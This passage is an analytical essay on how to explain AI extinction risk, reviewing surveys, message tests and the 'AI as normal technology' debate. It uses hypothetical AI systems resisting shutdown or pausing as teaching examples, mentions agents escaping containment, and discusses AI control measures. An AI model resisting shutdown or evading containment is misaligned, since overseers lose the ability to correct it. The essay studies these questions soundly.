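Asking people whether they understand, as AI Impacts did, is better than nothing. But people who have misunderstood an argument often don't know it, so many of them will say yes.

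Hou and colleagues, who tested whether describing AI in human terms makes a difference, did include a comprehension test. Participants answered questions after each article, nine in all, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven right. This is a sensible way to remove people who did not read, but a study of explainers should keep the low scorers, because they include readers who tried to understand and failed. The researchers dropped 63 of the 400 people who read about language models but only 3 of the 100 who read the "Doomsday" packet. Warnings of catastrophe may be easier to follow than an account of how the technology works, though the questions may not have been equally hard.

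Studies that compare messages have the same gap. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a study of fear appeals with 1,200 Americans, looked at perceptions of risk and support for regulation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how focus groups reacted to scripts.

Measuring both would not be very hard. Researchers could recruit people who have heard little about AI risk and randomly assign each of them to read one of three texts of equal length. The first would be the supermarket explanation, in which a system trained to deliver groceries on time has a reason to stop its manager from switching it off. The second would state the same conclusion vividly but leave out the steps that lead to it. The third would be AI Impacts' argument about music, introduced as a reason for concern so that all three groups got the same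 hint about what the researchers wanted.

Participants would first say how likely they think it is that people will lose control of AI. They would answer this before any questions about the argument, since having to explain an idea can change what someone thinks of it. They would then do four short tasks:

1. Explain to a friend, in a few sentences, why the delivery system might resist being switched off.
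2. Predict what a different system might do, such as one that assigns hospital beds and learns that the staff plan to pause it, and say why.
3. Say whether the problem would go away if the system had no feelings and no fear of death.
4. Give the best reason for thinking the argument is wrong.

The second task identifies people who have only memorised the example. The third identifies those who think the machine wants to live, as many newcomers assume. The last lets a sceptic score as highly as a believer. Two people would grade the answers without knowing which text each participant had read or how worried each participant was, giving a point for each correct step.

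Every participant would then fall into one of four groups, which call for quite different responses from a writer:

| | More worried than the music group's average | Not more worried |
|---|---|---|
| **Can explain the argument** | The argument probably persuaded them | They understand it and disagree, or were not moved by it |
| **Cannot explain it** | Tone, trust or a wish to please may have persuaded them | The gap is still there |

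Researchers currently count people in the left-hand column as successes and those in the right-hand column as failures, but the rows should matter more to a writer trying to close an inferential gap.

The study would not need an enormous sample. Suppose 40% of people who read the vivid text can explain the argument, compared with 55% of those who read the supermarket version. Researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. To retest everyone after a month, and allowing for losing as large a share of participants as Alexander did, they would need to start with about 260 in each of the three groups, or 780 altogether. Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 each for sessions that averaged 38 minutes. At that rate, the first session would cost about $13,000 before fees and grading, roughly a tenth of what 80,000 Hours spent on its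 film about *AI 2027*.

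## Should an introduction open with extinction, expert warnings or nearer harms?

A study like that would compare whole explanations, but a reader can stop reading after the first sentence, which also tells them what the subject is. Someone explaining AI risk might begin by saying that AI could kill everyone, that Nobel Prize winners have warned about it, or that AI could take the listener's job. Each opening has serious defenders, who disagree partly because they want different things from an audience.

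### Saying it first

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put their conclusion on the cover of their book and say in the introduction that they don't mean it as hyperbole. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares urges people who worry about AI to say what they actually believe, "loudly and often". He argues that listeners tend to treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems embarrassed by it, and are more likely to take the danger seriously if the speaker treats it as obvious and serious.

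Opening with nearer harms can hide the concern about extinction. Someone who hears first about AI and jobs will reasonably conclude that the worry is about jobs, and will think of remedies like retraining, which does nothing about a machine that resists its makers. If the speaker turns to extinction after twenty minutes, the listener may wonder what else the speaker has been holding back. A long argument is also easier to follow when the listener knows its conclusion from the start.

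ControlAI's experience gives some support for being direct. When the group began its campaign, people told it that lawmakers would never sign a statement with such strong wording, but about a third of the politicians García Martínez briefed did. Nobody offered a milder statement to a similar group, so we don't know whether it would have won more signatures. The Harvard event is less helpful, because a blunt title may mostly attract people who already accept its claim, and nearly everyone Kestin and Soares polled had agreed with the CAIS statement before anyone spoke.

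One of the better objections to opening with extinction comes from Yudkowsky himself, who warns that speakers look crazy when they rely on a point before the audience has reason to accept it. García Martínez, a policy adviser, describes how this happens in a meeting with a politician she has never met. If she says "AI poses an extinction risk", the natural response is "How so?", and she must then defend the most extreme claim in her argument before she has explained any of it.

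This objection is weaker against a book, which has room for an answer to "How so?", than against a headline or a six-minute talk. An introduction can state the conclusion first and still include the steps that lead to it, but a speaker who spends the first minutes on the conclusion has less time to explain those steps.

### Borrowing other people's names

García Martínez opens with the 2023 CAIS statement instead. She tells the politician that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, and hands over the list of signatories. She explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sometimes the politician remarks that even Bill Gates is on the list.

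García Martínez uses the signatories' names to make politicians want an explanation. Some are uneasy to find that the people building the technology signed the statement. She tells them that she felt the same and asked herself what was driving the concern, then explains how companies train AI systems.

The statement is a single 22-word sentence that gives no reasons, so it can't explain the risk by itself. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* notes that it attracted a wide range of prominent signatories. Leaving out the reasons probably made this possible, because people who disagreed about them could all sign. A newcomer who accepts the statement on trust has learned none of the seven steps.

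Politicians sometimes object that company chiefs who warn of extinction are only advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and that appeals to investors. An article on the website Flux suggests another motive: talking about a hypothetical threat costs companies much less than dealing with the harm their products do now.

ControlAI has two replies. Scientists who don't run AI companies, including Bengio and Hinton, have given the same warning, and Hinton left Google to speak about the risks. Current and former employees have also spoken out, and some were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do it. This is a good answer to the charge of advertising, because people don't usually give up that much to promote a former employer. It shows that they are sincere, though they could still be wrong. It doesn't answer the other charge, because even a sincere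 warning about the future could draw attention away from present harms.

A list of famous names can also mislead readers about what most AI researchers think. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked 3,718 researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% mentioned existential risk. More mentioned controlling or aligning future systems, and a much larger group worried about how people use AI once it leaves the lab. A researcher could worry most about misuse and still agree with the CAIS statement. But a politician who reads the list and later hears the 3% figure may feel misled. The explainer can avoid this by saying "some of the most prominent AI scientists" instead of "AI scientists".

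In AI Impacts' poll, expert opinion was the least effective of the real arguments at raising estimates, perhaps because it included a low number. ControlAI's list has no number. It also matters whom the audience trusts. Trippenbach and colleagues cite 1940s election research that found voters were influenced mainly by talking to respected people in their own communities. A Nobel Prize winner may impress a politician, but a parent may care more about what a teacher thinks.

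### Starting from jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues would begin with harms that people already care about. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI. Their argument is mainly political. Most people support regulating AI, but they rank it below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. When voters don't consider an issue important, lobbyists and officials largely decide what happens. So campaigners need to make AI matter more to voters, and three years of prominent warnings about extinction have not done that.

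In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Some 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, and 52% of parents worried about their child becoming friends with an AI. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" rose when the CAIS statement came out but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

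Trippenbach and colleagues don't want anyone to forget about extinction. They hope that anger about nearer harms will produce laws that also help with the larger danger, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for developers. Air quality, biodiversity and energy security were once separate issues too, and campaigners eventually combined them under "the environment". They concede that this might not happen with AI, and that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

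That is a reasonable plan for a campaign, but someone can demand age limits for chatbots without learning why a machine might resist being switched off. Someone writing an introduction to that argument needs to know whether starting with a nearer harm helps readers understand it.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post, makes a similar case with newer evidence. It cites a randomised trial by Social Change Lab, which studies social movements and had sought money for such experiments in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act (not a percentage of people), environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention.

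The post also points out that about 300 people attended PauseAI's largest protest, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is not very fair, because signing a petition takes a minute and attending a protest takes most of a day.

### What the message test measured

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their advice on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each, thinking about what would make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

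The method is called maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, each message gets this score:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

If 100 people saw a message, and 40 picked it as best and 10 as worst, it would score 0.3. Each person in the study saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times, which is plenty for ranking these particular messages.

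But the scores are only relative. Readers had to call one of the four messages the most compelling and one the least, whether they would sign a petition after reading any of them or never sign petitions at all. Something therefore has to finish near the bottom. Extinction could finish last because it puts people off, or because people find it fairly compelling but find the other messages more so.

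Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme scored about zero. A different message about extinction might have changed that theme's score as much, although Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme matters more than the wording.

The abstract slightly overstates the result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The winning theme also had a problem, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

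The most important limitation for someone writing an introduction is that the messages were all about the same length. People already know what losing a job means, so one sentence about jobs can make sense on its own. A sentence about extinction needs most of the seven steps, which don't fit in a message that short. The test therefore compares a claim with almost no inferential distance to one with a great deal, and the extinction claim would probably lose even if the full argument for it were excellent.

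The test also didn't measure what people understood, or whether those who chose jobs became more willing to consider extinction over time. To find out, researchers could put each of the three openings before the same explanation, test what readers understood, and count how many stopped reading after each opening.

### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weakness of extinction messages. They acknowledge that they inferred these from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI.

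The first explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people cling to what they already believe and dismiss whatever reminded them. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would then get attention but persuade few people. The message test doesn't fit this theory very well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people that they could die, and they did better than messages about extinction. Messages about children did better still, even though the focus groups kept mentioning teenagers who had killed themselves. The theory is about one's own death, which might explain the result for children but not for weapons.

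The second explanation is exponential growth bias, which makes people underestimate how fast AI could improve. This bias could well make *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. But it doesn't easily explain why job loss ranked first, because people who underestimate how fast AI will improve should also underestimate how many jobs it will take.

The third explanation is the self-reference effect. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, and Trippenbach and colleagues think a machine takeover is too remote from anyone's life for that. This is the most plausible of the three explanations, but it extends a finding about memory to what people care about. Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, reports a survey in which 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society. The top concerns were misinformation,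 scams and authoritarian control, the last of which is hardly personal for most people. Worry isn't the same as willingness to act, so the survey doesn't refute the explanation. In the message test, though, people without children ranked the messages about children second, which suggests that a harm can move people without affecting them directly.

Trippenbach and colleagues use a footnote to address the awkward case of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that changed how people thought about a seemingly abstract and unprecedented danger. They argue that nuclear war was not so abstract in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities in Europe and Asia. The point about the pictures is fair, but this was an American television film, and most of its first audience had never lived in a bombed city.

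Another footnote says that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk, and that people in AI safety are unusual because they can. A simpler explanation is that people in AI safety have usually spent hours learning the steps in the argument for existential risk, while most other people have heard only the conclusion. The message test can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't give anyone the steps.

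### Has worry about losing control fallen?

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says that Seismic found public concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more talk of existential risk. If that were true, it would be strong evidence that the warnings are failing. But Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite the same Seismic survey, say that concern has held steady at around 60% in various polls.

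The reported fall to 36% is not well supported, so it isn't good evidence against talking about extinction. Seismic ran the survey once, in June 2025, so showing a two-year change would require an earlier poll, and even a small change in the question could account for much of the difference. The Seismic Foundation's announcement of *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) gives figures for relationships and unemployment but mentions no fall in concern about control. The authors who work at Seismic are better placed than the forum post's writer to know what the survey found, though their "around 60%" is a loose summary that includes a 2023 British government survey and doesn't establish an exact level.

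People seem to think of the danger more often than they used to. The Existential Risk Observatory now finds that 34% of Americans name AI unprompted as a possible cause of human extinction, up from 12% in April 2023. It counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". The increase doesn't show that people consider extinction likely or would do anything about it.

The nearer harms that worry people also differ by country. Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank, published a newer Seismic poll in which Swedes were most pessimistic about AI's effects on disinformation and unemployment. They were more worried about unemployment than people in the five countries Seismic had surveyed a year earlier. Healthcare was one of the few areas where they expected AI to help. An opening about jobs might therefore work better in Sweden than in some other places, while one about AI in hospitals might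 produce more hope than worry.

### Fear and hope

An introduction that opens with extinction can go on to frighten people further or tell them what could prevent it. Johanna tested these approaches for a master's dissertation at Oxford by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three said that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. One focused on the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

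The frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk the most. Of its readers, 9% rated existential risk at the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it at the bottom was a third of the control group's. The mixed article had the second-largest effect and the hopeful one the third. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply shut out reminders of death, though readers found the frightening article less credible.

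The articles had different effects on what people wanted done:

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Support for a federal AI regulator | Higher than in the control group after all three articles, with no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause | Highest after the frightening article |
| Intention to read or talk more about the risks | Slightly higher after the frightening and hopeful articles |

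Support for a regulator was highest after the hopeful article, though this could be due to chance. Johanna found that support depended partly on whether people thought regulation would work. People who were more afraid also tended to support a regulator more. So if a writer says that everyone could die, it seems sensible to say fairly soon afterwards what people could do about it, provided the writer believes it would help.

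The experiment used only one article per tone, so other differences between the articles could explain the results. Johanna also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to be cautious. The experiment can't show whether to open with jobs or extinction, because all three articles were about catastrophe.

### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

Critics like the *Flux* writer fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, then said how concerned they were about different problems.

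The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Immediate harms worried people more in any case. Hoes does not seem to have wanted to defend warnings about extinction, and her announcement of the results refers to "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes the announcement and objects to that phrase, but accepts the finding.

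This is the largest study in this debate, and it is evidence against the claim that worrying about one risk leaves people less worried about others. It doesn't address competition for parliamentary time or front-page space, which are also limited. A warning could leave readers just as worried about biased hiring software and still take up time that legislators would have spent on it. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

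The finding also doesn't support the hope that concern about jobs will grow into concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi show that the two concerns can coexist, but someone can hold both without seeing a connection between them.

### From the opening to the argument

A nearer harm is more useful to an explainer if it illustrates a step in the argument. Job loss helps explain the claim that AI will exceed humans, because a system that replaces an accountant must be able to do an accountant's work. It then leads readers away from the rest of the argument, because an employer who replaces staff with AI gets what they want, and nothing in the example suggests that the system could pursue a different goal.

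A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a teenager is a better example for this purpose. Nobody at the company wrote the advice, so readers may ask where it came from, and the writer can then explain training. The example also suggests that a company can sell a system without knowing how it will behave. But a writer who uses a real child's death mainly to introduce superintelligence will strike many readers as callous, and an ordinary mistake can make the same point.

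The three openings also fit together more easily than their defenders' disagreements suggest. For example, an introduction could begin like this:

> Chatbots sometimes give people advice that their makers never wrote and don't want them to give. The makers trained the system rather than programming it line by line, so there is no line they can correct. Some of the scientists who helped invent this way of building AI think the same problem in a far more capable system could kill everyone.

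The reader starts with something familiar, learns the first step in the second sentence, and knows by the third how serious the worry is and who shares it. None of the experiments covered here tested an opening like this. The opening leaves much unexplained between bad advice and everyone's death, and a reader who notices will probably ask why people wouldn't just switch the system off.

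## When is disagreement not a failure of explanation?

Suppose an explainer patiently answers that reader, going through all seven steps, and the reader still isn't worried. The explainer can always say that the reader hasn't understood yet. Sometimes this is true, but the reader can't refute it, because the explainer can treat every objection as more proof of misunderstanding. Anyone can defend a weak argument this way, including an argument for astrology.

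One reader of Yudkowsky's essays turned his advice to speakers into advice for listeners. If an expert's argument seems to have a hole or sounds ridiculous, the listener should suspect a missing step, which is much more likely than a real flaw.

Whether this is good advice depends on how reliable the experts are. Suppose a newcomer sees a hole in 60% of a field's sound arguments, for lack of background, and in 90% of its unsound ones. If 95% of the field's arguments are sound, an apparent hole is a real flaw only about 7% of the time:

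P(flaw | apparent hole) = (0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 0.07

If only half of the arguments are sound, the figure is 60%, and the newcomer should take the suspicion seriously.

A student who finds a hole in a calculus textbook is in the first situation, since generations of mathematicians have checked the proofs. But people disagree about how reliable the arguments about AI risk are, so a listener who dismisses an objection by assuming they are reliable is reasoning in a circle. The advice is still a good reason to ask a question before objecting, and it applies equally to someone who worries about AI and finds a sceptic ridiculous.

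An account of why people disagree can leave out the well-informed critic. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorts sceptics into types: people without training in AI safety, AI researchers with the wrong speciality, professional sceptics, people who haven't read the literature, people who have met or understood only weak versions of the argument, and people with a bias or a conflict of interest. He calls sceptics smart and ethical and answers a long list of their objections, but his types don't include a person who has read the literature carefully, has nothing to gain, and thinks it is wrong.

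Yampolskiy compares an AI researcher who comments on safety to a cement expert who comments on where to put emergency exits. But specialists in emergency exits can study real fires, while AI safety researchers have no past AI takeovers to study. People who find the case for AI risk unconvincing also rarely go into AI safety, so counting only safety researchers as experts excludes most of the critics.

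### Asking the critic to explain it back

A fairer test is to ask the critic to restate the argument until its author agrees the restatement is accurate. If the critic can do this and still rejects the argument, the author should stop explaining and answer the objection.

The neighbour might say, "You think the machine would fight back because it wants to live." That fails the test, and the author should return to an earlier part of the explanation. But the neighbour might instead say, "You think nearly any lasting goal gives a clever machine a reason to avoid being switched off. I doubt that companies will build machines with lasting goals." This answer passes the test, so explaining instrumental convergence again would not help.

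The test doesn't work if the author thinks that everyone who understands the argument must agree with it, because then no critic's restatement will satisfy the author. To guard against this, the author could write down beforehand which points a fair restatement has to include. Or a third person could mix the critic's restatement with ones by people who accept the argument, and see whether the author can pick out the critic's. Passing doesn't show that the critic is right, and a critic who fails may still have found a real flaw in the one step they did follow.

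### Knowledge and attitudes

The *deficit model* is the view that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks information. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) describes how research in the 1980s encouraged this view. Scientists and governments wanted to know why people had become more suspicious of science, and surveys showed that Europeans and Americans knew little textbook science. According to the deficit model, people who learned the science behind nuclear power or genetics would mostly come to agree with the experts.

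Allum and colleagues compared people's knowledge of science with their attitudes to it, using 193 national surveys from 40 countries. The surveys measured knowledge with quiz questions, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves (they don't). After adjusting for age, sex and education, the researchers found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz had attitudes that were, on average, only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable.

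The figure was 0.14 for attitudes to science in general, but about zero for genetically modified food. Knowledge of biology predicted opinions about such food slightly better than general knowledge, at about 0.07 if one adds up the researchers' coefficients. Earlier British research that they review found that people who knew more science were less favourable to research on human embryos. Another study linked high knowledge to both very positive and very negative views of agricultural biotechnology.

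Explanation can still be useful. Its average effect is small but real, and a true-or-false quiz about lasers doesn't measure whether someone can follow a chain of reasoning. But given these figures, missing information seems unlikely to account for most of the disagreement. Someone who thinks that embryos have rights won't give up that view after learning how cells divide. Researchers have therefore looked at other influences, especially how much people trust scientists, regulators and industry.

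The same influences affect opinions about AI. Two people with different values could both put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and one might accept it for the sake of curing diseases while the other finds it monstrous. The parliamentarian who expected a company's board to step in trusted an institution. Identity can matter too. Yampolskiy quotes the researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that superintelligence threatens people's sense of their own worth, so some may reject the idea even if it is true. People whose friends, job and reputation depend on the danger being real also have a reason to resist information.

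Each side in the AI debate can also use the deficit model against the other. Companies can attribute worry about AI to a poor understanding of the technology, and campaigners can attribute a lack of worry to the same cause.

### People who know how AI works

AI researchers are a good group to examine because most of them have technical knowledge. Field sent his survey mainly to researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and only 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers.

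Their opinions fell into two clusters. People in the more sceptical cluster, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", think AI has no goals and that people can always turn it off. Those who see AI as "an uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

Respondents who knew the vocabulary of AI safety leaned towards the second view. One term was "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those who knew this term at least fairly well, 15% thought we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

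The survey supports this only weakly. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Some of that correlation probably comes from the safety researchers, who know the terms because of their work. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means.

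Field also tried giving people something to read. Respondents rated nine statements, spent up to five minutes on a randomly assigned passage, and rated the statements again. The four passages were:

- Stuart Russell's summary of the fears about alignment
- an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, mostly about technologies other than AI
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
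- a *WIRED* article, as a baseline, that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk

Readers rated Russell's passage most favourably. Concern rose slightly overall, but Field found no significant effect of any passage.

Field takes this as a sign that the two clusters are robust worldviews. They may be, but only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference between two passages only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which would be a surprisingly large effect for five minutes' reading. Field also didn't check whether people understood what they read, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the passages failed to explain the argument or people understood it and rejected it.

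Some of the written comments don't look like misunderstandings. One respondent objected to forecasting from a line on a graph, arguing that the number of transistors on a chip doubled for decades, but extending that trend indefinitely would require transistors smaller than physics allows. Another thought that catastrophic risk comes from slow harm to society, such as growing inequality and the loss of a shared view of the world, and that the top misconception is that it comes from rogue AI.

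An older pilot study raises a similar problem. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate introductory materials by how much they liked, agreed with and learned from them. The researchers preferred technical pieces by other machine learning researchers, and rated a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt highest. They tended not to like Cotra's essay about the child with a company to run, or a piece by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. They objected to the philosophy, speculation and focus on existential risk, and wanted more evidence.

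A commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's posts make no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mention alignment. The researchers may therefore have liked them best because they contain so little of the argument, rather than because their style suits specialists. Another commenter suggested swapping the authors' names to see how much of the preference came from respect for colleagues. The study had 28 participants, who gave their ratings before most people had used a chatbot, so it is weak evidence of what specialists would find convincing now.

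### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are familiar with the arguments about AI risk, but they reject the picture of AI as an approaching superintelligence. They explain why in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so it predicts that AI will change a great deal. It also accepts that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But it argues that AI helps or harms people when somebody uses it, and that putting it to use takes much longer than inventing it. A company has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, until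 owners redesigned them around the production line.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters for loss of control, not intelligence. For the feared disaster to happen, growing capabilities must first give AI systems enormous power, and the systems must then use it against people. In their view, people who fear superintelligence doubt that the first step can be prevented, so they rely on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep AI systems from getting that power by giving each system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, making its actions reversible where possible, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit.

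They treat competition as an old problem too. Steamboat, mining and aviation companies sacrificed safety to compete until regulation made them bear the costs. So although they accept that AI will improve, they reject the sixth of the seven steps, that people could find such a system hard to stop, and they think governments can manage the seventh. Explaining the orthogonality thesis to them again would not help.

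They also make two testable predictions: AI will not do much better than trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting events like elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They don't think charity donations are a good test of the second prediction, because people often give willingly.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, which includes Scott Alexander. It argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to the troubles of a hospital program for predicting sepsis. The reply counters that 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and that this use has mostly bypassed institutions. It adds that AI companies can adopt their own systems fastest of all.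 The team expects them to use AI to improve AI, and thinks that within 2 to 10 years this will produce systems so capable that any list of things AI can't do will be irrelevant.

The team also mocks the claim that superintelligence is incoherent because intelligence has no single scale. Size has no single scale either, they reply, and a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. This answers the claim well, and the point about doctors is a good answer to anyone who thinks adoption must be slow. The case for self-improvement is harder to judge, because the reply mostly refers readers to the team's own forecasts. Another critic objects more simply, in *AI is not normal technology* (2026), that the effects of AI could arrive gradually at first without the technology being normal.

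Narayanan and Kapoor thought that Alexander had mostly talked past them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that he treats self-improvement as a central point of disagreement. They think an AI that improved its own design would still face the same obstacles in the outside world. He had answered their prediction about forecasting by saying that there was no evolutionary pressure on the savannah for humans to become perfect forecasters, but they had argued that human ability comes from tools and knowledge, not biology. After several readings, they still couldn't work out where they disagreed with him.

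So Narayanan and Kapoor thought that the person who wrote one of the best-liked explainers of AI risk had failed to restate their view. He could still be right about self-improvement, and they admit that they should have been more explicit about it. They also told some of their supporters that they might not have understood the essay. Interest in it had risen after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, but its argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. Narayanan and Kapoor now prefer moderated conversations to exchanges of essays, partly because each side can ask stupid questions.

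The journalist Derek Thompson seems to have understood them better. He praises the essay warmly and then asks what happens if it is wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan, in a May 2026 post in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, report that he accepts their argument about jobs but not the one about safety, since he thinks AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't expect. They don't complain that he misread them. They grant that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything, but argue that strengthening society's defences would work better than restricting what companies can release. Both sides understand each other, so further explanation is unlikely to end their disagreement.

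When explanation doesn't resolve a disagreement, evidence might. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against this, since OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart and failed. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that running such a test without an internet connection is a very ordinary precaution.

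### Teaching and persuading

Teaching succeeds when people can judge the argument for themselves, and some of them will then reject it. This aim can conflict with a campaigner's aim of winning agreement. In AI Impacts' first small poll, estimates of the danger fell among people who also saw counterarguments, so an explainer that omits unresolved objections may persuade more people but inform them less.

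Commenters on Gates and Burns's study disagreed about how far an introduction may go to persuade. One suggested starting with uncontroversial ideas that fit what researchers already believe, so that the researchers might be more open to the argument about existential risk months later. Another found this frightening, because choosing arguments for how well they convince people works equally well for false conclusions. The first commenter replied that the suggestion didn't involve saying anything untrue, and that opponents were welcome to try the same approach in return.

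That is a reasonable defence of putting easy ideas first, as any teacher does, but a poor defence of leaving out an objection altogether. A writer who is unsure whether an omission is fair could ask whether readers would feel cheated if they learned the reason for it. Most readers would accept an omission made to save space, but not one made for fear that the objection would make them less worried.

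An introduction to AI risk should include the opposing case even if its writer thinks AI could kill everyone. People who hear a fire alarm can look for smoke, but newcomers have no such quick way to check a claim about superintelligence. Anyone convinced of an emergency could also use it to justify omitting opposing arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology, and they could cite that danger as a reason to leave out the case for self-improving AI. Their readers would then be as badly informed as readers of an introduction that left out the sceptical case.

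No introduction can answer every objection. It should at least mention those that well-informed people hold and that would change the conclusion if they were right. Even a single page has room for something like this:

Some computer scientists expect AI to keep improving but doubt that people will lose control of it, because they think organisations will adopt it slowly and engineers will be able to limit what it has access to.

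The writer can check a passage like this by sending it to someone who holds the view and asking whether it is fair.
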